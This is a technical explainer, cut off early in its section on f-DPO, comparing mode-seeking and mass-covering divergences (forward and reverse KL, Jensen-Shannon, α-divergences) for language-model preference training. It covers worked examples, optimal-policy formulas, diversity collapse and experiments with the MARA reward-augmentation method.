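# Choosing a Mode-Seeking or Mass-Covering Training Objective by How Many Acceptable Answers a Task Has

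## Forward and reverse divergence, and the idea of matching them to the task

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on human preferences or rewards, so that its answers become more helpful or more often correct. This further training moves the model's probabilities towards a preferred distribution of outputs, and it depends on a measure of how far apart two distributions are, called a divergence. Divergences differ in how heavily they penalize different errors. A model trained with a mode-seeking divergence tends to concentrate on a few likely outputs and neglect the rest. A model trained with a mass-covering divergence tends to give some probability to everything the preferred distribution makes likely, even if that means producing some poor outputs. A common proposal is to choose between the two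 by the number of acceptable answers, using a mode-seeking divergence for tasks with one right answer, such as a sum, and a mass-covering one for tasks with many, such as writing a poem.

### Models, rewards and preferences

Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the vocabulary of possible tokens at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. The probability of the whole output y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For each prompt, the model is therefore a distribution over all possible outputs, and its diversity is a property of that distribution. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term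 from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

The reference model is a fixed starting model, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train on example answers. The training objective penalizes large departures from the reference model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty.

A reward is a score for an output, given by people or a program. In preference training, annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns scores that fit their choices, commonly under the Bradley-Terry model, in which output i beats output j with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_j − r_i)), where r is the score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to raise that score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.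 A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching a final number against the known result or running a program against tests, and is usually 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise.

The matching proposal is motivated by a worry about diversity collapse, in which a model's outputs for the same prompt become less varied during training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that training on verifiable rewards makes models more accurate but means they gain less from extra attempts. Researchers usually measure this gain with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model always gives the same output to a prompt, its pass@100 is equal to its pass@1.

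### KL in its two directions

The most common divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions p and q over outputs,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The sum is over all outputs y, and the unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the weights in the sum come from the distribution on the left.

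Let p now be the reference model or some target, and π the policy. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), is an average over the outputs that p produces. It becomes large when p often produces something that the policy almost never does, and infinite when the policy gives such an output zero probability. Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), is an average over the policy's own outputs, so it becomes large when the policy produces things that are unlikely under p. An output the policy never produces adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is under p. This is why forward KL has the older names "zero-avoiding" and inclusive, and reverse KL has the older names "zero-forcing" and exclusive.

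Both belong to the family of f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, its generator:

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(y) f( p(y) / q(y) ).

The letters here stand for any two distributions. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) puts the policy in the left slot and the target in the right, so the argument of f is t = π(y)/p(y), the policy's probability for an output divided by the target's. The table below lists the generators for that order. The third column gives the penalty for each unit of target probability on outputs to which the policy gives zero probability, and the fourth gives the penalty for each unit of policy probability on outputs to which the target gives zero probability.

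| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Cost of omission | Cost of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t + t − 1 | unlimited | 1 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)) | 1/α | 1/(1 − α) |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Reverse KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | unlimited |

Many papers omit the extra terms and write the two KL generators as −log t and t log t. Those terms sum to zero over complete distributions, so omitting them doesn't change the divergence. The textbook Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. The Jensen-Shannon generator above, which Go and colleagues use, gives twice that value.

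The α family runs between the two KLs, approaching forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Values in between trade off the two penalties in the table. Papers use different conventions, which makes this literature harder to read. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) numbers the family from the other end, so its α is one minus the α in the table. *f-PO* (2024) notes in a footnote that its order of arguments reverses the usual reading of each divergence's behaviour.

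### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and the target gives each a probability of 0.495, with 0.01 left over for junk. Suppose the policy can take only two shapes, concentrated or spread. The concentrated policy gives A, B and junk probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the spread policy gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

| | Concentrated policy | Spread policy |
|---|---|---|
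| Reverse KL, nats | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Forward KL, nats | 1.59 | 0.31 |

Training with reverse KL would therefore end at the concentrated policy, and training with forward KL would end at the spread one. The individual terms show why. The concentrated policy's forward KL comes almost entirely from B, which the target produces half the time and the policy produces one time in a hundred. That term is 0.495 × log(49.5), or about 1.93 nats, and is partly offset by a negative term for A. The spread policy's reverse KL comes from junk, which the policy produces thirty times as often as the target does. That term is 0.30 × log(30), or about 1.02 nats.

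In this example, the intermediate divergences tend to rank the two policies as forward KL does. The standard Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.19 for the concentrated policy and 0.10 for the spread one, so it also ranks the spread policy as better. In the α family, the ranking reverses only near α = 0.88, close to the reverse-KL end. The α at which this happens would change with different numbers in the example.

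Each policy is better in some cases. A user who asks once gets an acceptable answer 99% of the time from the concentrated policy and 70% of the time from the spread one. But if only B turns out to be correct and the user can check ten samples, the chance of finding B is about 10% with the concentrated policy and about 99% with the spread one.

The conflict exists only because the policy cannot equal the target. If the policy could take the shape (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), both divergences would be zero there, and both kinds of training would have the same optimum. Go and colleagues state this for f-divergences generally: when the policy can represent the target, every choice of divergence leads to the same optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They fit a target with several peaks,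 first with a single bell curve and then with a flexible table of probabilities. The bell curve covers one peak under reverse KL and stretches across the peaks under forward KL. The flexible table comes close to the whole target under either.

A large language model is far more like the table than the bell curve. This weakens the textbook intuition, but the intuition can still apply because training may not find the optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the equivalence of the two directions assumes enough capacity and exact optimization, which rarely hold when a small model learns from a large one.

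### The matching proposal

Roitman explicitly proposes this matching for a version of DPO that lets the user select the divergence. He recommends forward KL for creative tasks where diversity matters most, reverse KL for tasks with a single correct answer, Jensen-Shannon for a balance, and the α family for tuning the trade-off continuously. This advice can be tested. If it is right, a mode-seeking divergence should raise accuracy where few answers are acceptable, without any loss that matters, and a mass-covering one should preserve valuable variety where many are acceptable, with a tolerable loss of quality.

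A simple example shows why a reverse KL penalty may suit tasks with one acceptable answer better than a forward one. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, always in the same words, and is wrong in various ways the other 70%. A policy that has learned to be right every time has a reverse KL from that reference of log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because it no longer produces the reference's mistakes. A forward penalty therefore grows without limit as the policy's errors disappear. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one on mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that this is because forward KL keeps the policy more random than mathematics needs. This result is consistent with the example, but it covers only one small model and one kind of task.

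The argument depends on there being errors in the distribution the policy has to match. If that distribution contained only the correct answer, a policy that always gave that answer would have zero divergence in both directions, so there would be no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

A task with several correct answers does not always need a model that produces all of them. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty correct replies, but a model that always says "Peru" is never wrong. Covering the other answers is worthwhile only if someone has a use for them. Kruszewski and colleagues give one such use in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. A user can sample hundreds of attempts and keep whichever passes, and some hard theorems may be solved only by a derivation that the model rarely produces. They distinguish precision, the probability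 that a single sample is correct, from coverage, the probability that at least one of a large number is correct. Reverse KL favours precision, and forward KL favours coverage. The number of correct answers is not enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on how people will use the samples.

The case for coverage is more direct in open-ended work, because variety is part of what people want. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke. Each joke may be acceptable on its own, but the repetition is a fault.

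Other researchers have recommended the opposite matching. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". They argue that forward KL works well for classification because the student can cover the few possible outputs. For open-ended writing they recommend reverse KL, because the teacher's distribution has more modes than the student can express. A student that tries to cover them all puts probability between them, on text the teacher would almost never generate. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise calls mass-covering objectives more suitable for close-ended tasks.

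The two camps agree about the mathematics but differ over whether the policy has the capacity to represent all the acceptable answers. The students in *MiniLLM* were often much smaller than their teachers, with as few as 120 million parameters against 1.5 billion. In preference training, the policy normally begins as a copy of the reference model, so it can represent everything the reference does. The capacity argument is much weaker there, but it still applies to some extent because a target reshaped by rewards may be harder to represent than the reference was.

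*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) uses a driving-style example to show why the policy's capacity matters. Expert demonstrations pass a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the policy can only be a bell curve of fixed width. If it covers both routes, it also covers the space between them, where the tree is. Reverse KL gives a policy that always turns left or always turns right, which is safe. A mass-covering objective is therefore the wrong choice here, even though the task has two acceptable answers.

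Reverse KL also does not reliably improve quality. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives a dialogue example with many acceptable replies. The student trained with forward KL wrote a short, generic reply, while the one trained with reverse KL wrote a detailed but ungrammatical and incoherent one. Students trained with Jensen-Shannon or total variation, both symmetric f-divergences, wrote replies that were detailed and coherent. This is a single illustrative example, so it is only weak evidence against a rule that offers just forward and reverse KL.

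The direction may also often matter little. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared the two KLs in reinforcement learning outside language in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*. In simple environments with continuous actions, forward KL could produce more exploration and a worse final policy. With discrete actions, they saw no significant difference. Choosing a token is a discrete action, but their test problems were very different from language modeling.

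### Different answers and different routes

The proposal relies on a count of acceptable answers, which depends on whether we count final answers or written solutions. Take "How many divisors does 196 have?", a question that Jain and colleagues use. The only correct answer is 9, but one can get there by listing the divisors, or by factoring 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplying (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). The task therefore has one acceptable final answer but many acceptable written solutions.

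A solution mode is a class of correct outputs that count as the same answer or the same method, and writers need to specify which meaning they intend each time. Suppose the reference model and the policy always answer correctly, but the reference model lists the divisors half the time and factors the number the other half, while the policy always factors. Their distributions over final answers are identical, so every divergence between those distributions is zero. Over methods, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the forward KL is infinite. Divergences in training normally compare distributions over whole texts, which include the method, so a mathematics problem can be a one-answer task for scoring and a many-answer task for the divergence.

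Jain and colleagues build this distinction into a taxonomy of eight kinds of task, each with its own notion of a meaningful difference:

| Example | Meaningful difference between outputs |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer |
| Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | A different random result |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | A different solution strategy |
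| Design a room for comfort and minimal energy use. | A different solution strategy |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view |

The die has six acceptable answers and their proportions matter too, so a model that rolls a three half the time is faulty even if it covers all six faces. In a check with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of responses, people who had seen the relevant definition of difference and people who had not gave closely matching judgments (correlation 0.90). The check left out mathematical problem-solving because the annotators lacked the training for it, so it offers no support for the distinction between answers and routes in particular. The remedy that Jain and colleagues propose also relies on prompting. Their work supports the premise that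 the right amount of variety depends on the task, but it does not address whether a divergence can deliver that variety. A training scheme would also need some estimate of how many answers each prompt allows.

### Three places where a divergence can enter

Papers that speak of "using forward KL" can mean quite different procedures. One is a penalty towards the reference model. The policy then maximizes

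E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref),

the expected reward over its own outputs minus β times its divergence D from the reference. Reverse KL is the usual choice for D. Swapping in forward KL is the most literal way to make training mass-covering, although GX-Chen and colleagues show that a penalty's direction need not decide how many answers the trained policy covers. Many recent recipes have no such penalty to change. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 do without it.

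A divergence can also measure the fit between the policy and a target distribution. The developer first defines this target, for instance the reference model's outputs with every incorrect one removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and then picks a divergence to bring the policy close to it. Supervised fine-tuning is a familiar case, since its loss, the average of −log π(y|x) over the example answers, equals the forward KL from the data to the policy plus a constant. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that having to cover every training text makes the model assign probability to sequences it has never seen, and that this is why it can write new, valid sentences. Reverse KL can suit a developer who wants to imitate some aspects of the examples perfectly and discard others, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*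 (2026), but it requires sampling fresh answers from the policy during training.

The two uses coincide for reverse KL. Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a particular target distribution, the one that would score best under the objective if the policy could represent any distribution. Lambert calls this target the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. But GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, training with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. Changing the penalty is therefore different from changing the measure of fit, even if developers describe both as a move to forward KL.

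The remaining place is inside a preference loss. Wang and colleagues generalize DPO so that, for a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the policy minimizes

−log σ( β f′(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and f′ is the derivative of the generator. With reverse KL, f′ is the logarithm up to a constant and the formula becomes ordinary DPO. The divergence in this loss began as a penalty towards the reference, but the training data are now fixed pairs of outputs, and f determines how strongly a given change in the policy's probabilities counts as a preference.

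The same method can therefore be described as using both forward and reverse KL. DPO is derived from a reverse KL penalty, yet *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that a general form of its loss corresponds to forward KL when the policy is compared with the optimal policy. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different pairs of distributions. Roitman's advice to use forward KL for creative tasks concerns the choice of f in a preference loss, while the opposite advice in *MiniLLM* concerns how a student is fitted to its teacher. A result for one therefore does not directly refute the other.

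## What the optimal model looks like under each penalty

If training works perfectly and the policy can represent any distribution, the formula for the optimal policy gives the probability of every acceptable answer. Under a KL penalty in either direction, those probabilities depend heavily on the rewards, the reference model and β. The direction matters less than the matching proposal implies, and with right-or-wrong rewards it has no effect on the relative probabilities of correct answers.

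### The target under a reverse KL penalty

Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective with a reverse KL penalty is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

Taking out the factor −β gathers everything into one average:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive, but it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all outputs, Z, gives a proper distribution,

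G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π‖G) + β log Z.

Z does not depend on the policy, so raising J is the same as lowering the reverse KL from the policy to G. This holds at every step of training, since the two gradients differ only by the factor −β. J is highest when π equals G, the reward-tilted reference described earlier.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and credits Korbak and co-authors with a clear statement of the equivalence in 2022. Korbak, Elsahar, Kruszewski and Dymetman developed the distribution-matching view in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

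Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and G is the posterior. If β is 1 and the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, G is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. One could sample from G without any training by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with the probability that it is inoffensive.

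The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target from approximating it. A policy can lack variety because the developer chose a narrow target, or because training missed a broad one. Korbak and colleagues saw the KL penalty as protection against a narrow target. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, or on several if they tie, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They argue that the penalty preserves the fluency and diversity of the reference model, but whether it does depends on the numbers that go into G.

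### The target under a forward KL penalty

With a forward KL penalty, the part of the objective that depends on the policy is

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y).

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe the first sum as a reinforcement learning term and the second as imitation of the reference model. To find the maximum, one adds a multiplier Λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative for each output to zero:

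r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) − Λ = 0.

Solving for π gives

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Λ has to be larger than the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or infinite. Exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one, and finding it generally requires a numerical method. GX-Chen and colleagues had derived the same formula in 2025. The formula assumes that the reference model gives some probability to an output with the highest reward. If the reference model never produces any of the outputs with the highest reward, the forward optimum can still put probability on them, but the reverse optimum cannot.

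To compare the two targets, suppose the reference model gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers 68% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1.

| | Reference model | Target, reverse KL penalty | Target, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| B | 2% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
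| Wrong answers | 68% | 0.01% | 6.6% |

The forward penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes. A is fifteen times as common as B in all three columns.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the optimal model under either penalty is the reference model with the probability of every correct output multiplied by one number and that of every wrong output by another. Switching between the forward and reverse penalties therefore changes only the optimal model's proportion of correct to wrong outputs, which changing β can also do. Here, the reverse penalty with β at about 0.29 has the same optimal model as the forward penalty with β at 0.1.

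The same reasoning extends to other f-divergences. Each optimum is π_ref(y) times a factor that depends on the output only through its reward. Zhang and Ba list these factors for several divergences. For the generators given earlier, with s = (r(y) − λ)/β and λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one, they are:

| Penalty | Factor multiplying π_ref(y) |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^s |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − (1 − α)s)^(−1/(1 − α)) |
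| Jensen-Shannon | 1 / (2e^(−s) − 1) |
| Forward KL | 1 / (1 − s) |

### Why the forward penalty's gradient is not a forward KL gradient

Comparing two gradients shows why a forward penalty does not make training minimize forward KL to a fixed target. The gradient of the forward KL to such a target h, with its sign reversed, is

Σ h(y) ∇log π(y),

in which each output has a constant weight, h(y). The gradient of the forward-penalized objective is

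Σ [ π(y) r(y) + β π_ref(y) ] ∇log π(y).

These weights contain the policy itself, so they change as it learns. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the gradient, so the weights can be written in more than one way. But GX-Chen and colleagues prove that rewriting them this way removes the policy only in trivial cases, such as when every output has the same reward.

A true forward KL keeps pushing up a neglected answer's probability with its full target weight. Under a forward penalty, the reward's share of that push shrinks as the answer's probability falls. Once the policy has almost stopped producing B, only the imitation term still supports it, with a weight of β times 0.02, or 0.00002 if β is 0.001.

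Minimizing the true forward KL to G would require supervised fine-tuning on samples from G, which are generally unavailable. Filtering the model's own outputs for high reward and training on those that remain approximates this. Korbak and colleagues also point to Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes forward KL to a target and gets results comparable with penalized reinforcement learning. A developer who wants forward KL's covering behaviour needs a method of this kind, because changing the penalty does not produce it.

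Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, estimates its penalty from sampled tokens. Zhang and Ba show that this estimate averages to the reverse KL, but its gradient is that of the forward KL. Some training runs described as using a reverse penalty may therefore have used a forward one in effect.

### The odds between two outputs

Dividing G(y₁) by G(y₂) cancels the constant Z and leaves

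log( G(y₁)/G(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive three results from this line.

If the reference model makes both outputs equally likely, the optimal policy's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). With a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, which the researchers call a commonly used value, the odds are e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to one. A gap of 0.1 can be tiny on a reward model's scale. In one of their experiments, training raised the average score by more than four points. If a reward model scores two equally good poems 0.1 apart through noise, the optimal policy writes only one of them. It would also drop an answer that a minority of people prefer if that answer's average score were slightly lower. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness leads to the same problem.

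When two outputs have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so their relative odds match the reference model's for any β. With verifiable rewards, correct answers usually all receive the same reward. Lowering β therefore makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to the other correct ones. The same is true for forward KL.

This second result is a weaker form of collapse than the first. In the example above, B is still fifteen times rarer than A, but its probability rises from 2% to 6.2% because wrong answers no longer take up any probability. The chance of seeing B at least once in ten samples rises from about 18% to about 48%. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and this target does not meet that definition. But it makes every correct answer more likely than before, so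 it cannot explain why a trained model would stop producing correct answers that it used to produce.

The remaining case is an output with a higher reward but a lower reference probability. The two outputs are equally likely when

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

In the researchers' example, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the optimal model when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the common output is about 1.3 times as likely as the rare one. At β = 0.10, the rare one is about 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Both outputs have substantial probability at the larger values of β, but so do many poor ones if β is large enough. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed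 these patterns in simulations with a table of 100 possible outputs.

The two penalties differ mainly when rewards are graded. If the reference model splits almost all its probability equally between two outputs, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001, the optimal model favors the higher-reward output by about 10^43 to one under the reverse penalty and about 200 to one under the forward penalty. Even under the forward penalty, the lower-reward output gets only about half a percent of the probability.

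The drawback of this gentleness is that, for a given balance among the best outputs, the forward penalty always leaves more probability on the bad ones than the reverse penalty does. Zhang and Ba show that a forward penalty has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with a transformed reward, −β log(Λ − r) plus a constant. The transformation is convex, so it enlarges reward differences near the top of the scale relative to those lower down. Suppose three outputs have equal reference probability and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and β is set for each penalty so that the best output is twice as likely as the second best. The best output is then 1,024 times as likely as the worst under the reverse penalty, but only 11 times as likely under the forward penalty. This is a problem for the advice to use the forward penalty in creative work.

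Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse, but much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. But if one output is 10^43 times as likely as another, nobody will ever see the less likely one, even though its probability is nonzero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. The odds formula is consistent with this, since the reward term grows without limit as β shrinks while the reference term stays fixed. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which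 leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards.

### Building a target that covers the good answers

A developer can choose the reward to produce the target they want. Setting r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) makes the optimum under a reverse penalty equal to p, for any distribution p over outputs that the reference model can produce. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this sort to exactly recover a target with two peaks. So a model trained with a reverse penalty can cover several modes.

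GX-Chen and colleagues apply the idea in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It changes the rewards within each training batch and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current policy and score them.
2. Among the outputs that score at least a threshold τ, pick the one that the reference model makes most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every output y that scores at least τ with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
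4. Leave the rewards of all other outputs as they were.
5. Update the policy with the new rewards.

If the range of the reward is known in advance, τ can be a constant. Otherwise, τ can be a high percentile of the scores in the batch.

The third step gives good outputs a larger reward the rarer they are under the reference model. Substituting the new reward into the formula for G cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output. In the earlier example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, and the target becomes 50% A and 50% B, with about 0.005% left for wrong answers. When β is 0.001, the bonus is only 0.0027, so a small change in reward can correct a large imbalance.

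The derivation covers only the reverse penalty. Putting the same augmented rewards into the forward formula gives about 11% A, 84% B and 5% wrong answers, so the bonus overcorrects in this example. In the researchers' simulations, however, good outputs ended up about equally likely under both penalties.

MARA also has drawbacks that follow from its definition. Every output above the threshold gets the anchor's score in place of its own, so the target gives a brilliant story and one that barely passes the same probability. Because the target is uniform over whole texts rather than solution methods, a method that can be worded in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of a method with one wording. Finally, the bonus applies only to outputs that the policy samples, so a correct answer that never appears in a batch gets no bonus.

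### Tests of MARA

In the simplest of three experiments in their October 2025 preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with equal chances. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Under ordinary training with several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs shown settled on a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model produced more often. In many runs with MARA, the model still learned the format but produced the two numbers about equally often. Under both directions of penalty, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and gave more varied answers.

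The ordinary runs only partly fit the theory. Since both answers earned the same reward, the optimal policy should have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, a run that ended with only 1s was more skewed than the optimal policy, and any run that settled on 2 favored the answer that policy made less likely. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

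The second experiment used open-ended questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and scored the answers with a reward model. For testing, they sampled ten answers to each question in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model. In the table below, RLOO is the ordinary algorithm to which they added MARA.

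| | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did better than both ordinary algorithms on test reward, variety of wording and the number of functionally distinct answers. But every trained model scored below the starting model on semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. MARA with a reverse penalty scored lowest.

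The gains are also uncertain. The standard errors are about 0.1 for test reward and 0.25 for distinct answers. MARA with a forward penalty is about two standard errors ahead of RLOO on both, while the reverse version's lead could easily be chance. The forward version produced more distinct answers than the reverse one, which mildly favours the matching proposal, but that gap is also within the noise. The table has no run labelled as a forward penalty without MARA, so we can't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction.

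The third experiment was in drug discovery, where language models write molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. The researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, and limited each run to 10,000 reward evaluations. Across two versions of the reward and two quality thresholds, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules on average. At the stricter threshold, it needed about 10% fewer evaluations to find the first hundred.

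The additional molecules did not make the sets more varied in structure. The number of clearly different groups of molecules in a set fell from 67 to 59 at the lower threshold on the first version of the reward, and barely changed in the other comparisons. Those comparisons use one value of a REINVENT setting called sigma. Across all three values tested, MARA found more molecules in nine of twelve comparisons, but REINVENT found more in all but one of the comparisons at the middle value. GX-Chen and colleagues state on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The 1-or-2 task supports that claim well, but the other two experiments support it only on some measures.

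### How far this undermines the proposal

The first preprint states that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, lists the type of penalty among the things that define the target. It states that the penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. This fits the formulas better, because the direction of the KL changes the target when rewards are graded. Both versions make the central claim that, with a small β or equal rewards, the target tends to concentrate on one high-reward region under either penalty.

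According to this analysis, there is little reason to choose a penalty by counting answers when rewards are right-or-wrong, because forward and reverse KL penalties have the same possible optima and neither changes the relative probabilities of the correct answers. For open-ended tasks the choice has some effect, but the forward penalty gets its coverage partly by giving probability to poor outputs, and a reverse penalty can also cover several good answers if β is larger or the reward is rewritten. The analysis does not apply to using forward KL to fit a policy to a target the developer has already chosen, where the direction matters if the policy cannot fully match the target.

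Real policies fall short of the optimum because one set of parameters has to serve every prompt, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the policy learns only from outputs it samples. No training run will reach odds of 10^43 to one, so such figures describe the direction in which the objective pushes the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is mainly about the final optimum, and they ran their experiments partly to see whether it helps when training stops early. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation in which reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward answer the policy finds. Something like this could explain the runs in the 1-or-2 task that went beyond their target.

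The analysis is least informative about recipes that drop the penalty. When β is zero and all correct answers earn the same reward, every distribution over those answers is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer and one that gives each equally often. The starting model and the course of training then determine which distribution the policy learns.

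## Preference-training methods with a choice of divergence

Researchers can change the divergence in direct preference optimization (DPO) by replacing one function in its loss, so much of the direct evidence on how divergences affect quality and variety comes from DPO and its relatives. Most of these experiments use only tasks with many acceptable answers, such as dialogue and summarization, so they can't show whether the best divergence depends on how many acceptable answers a task has.

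### From DPO to f-DPO

Under a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

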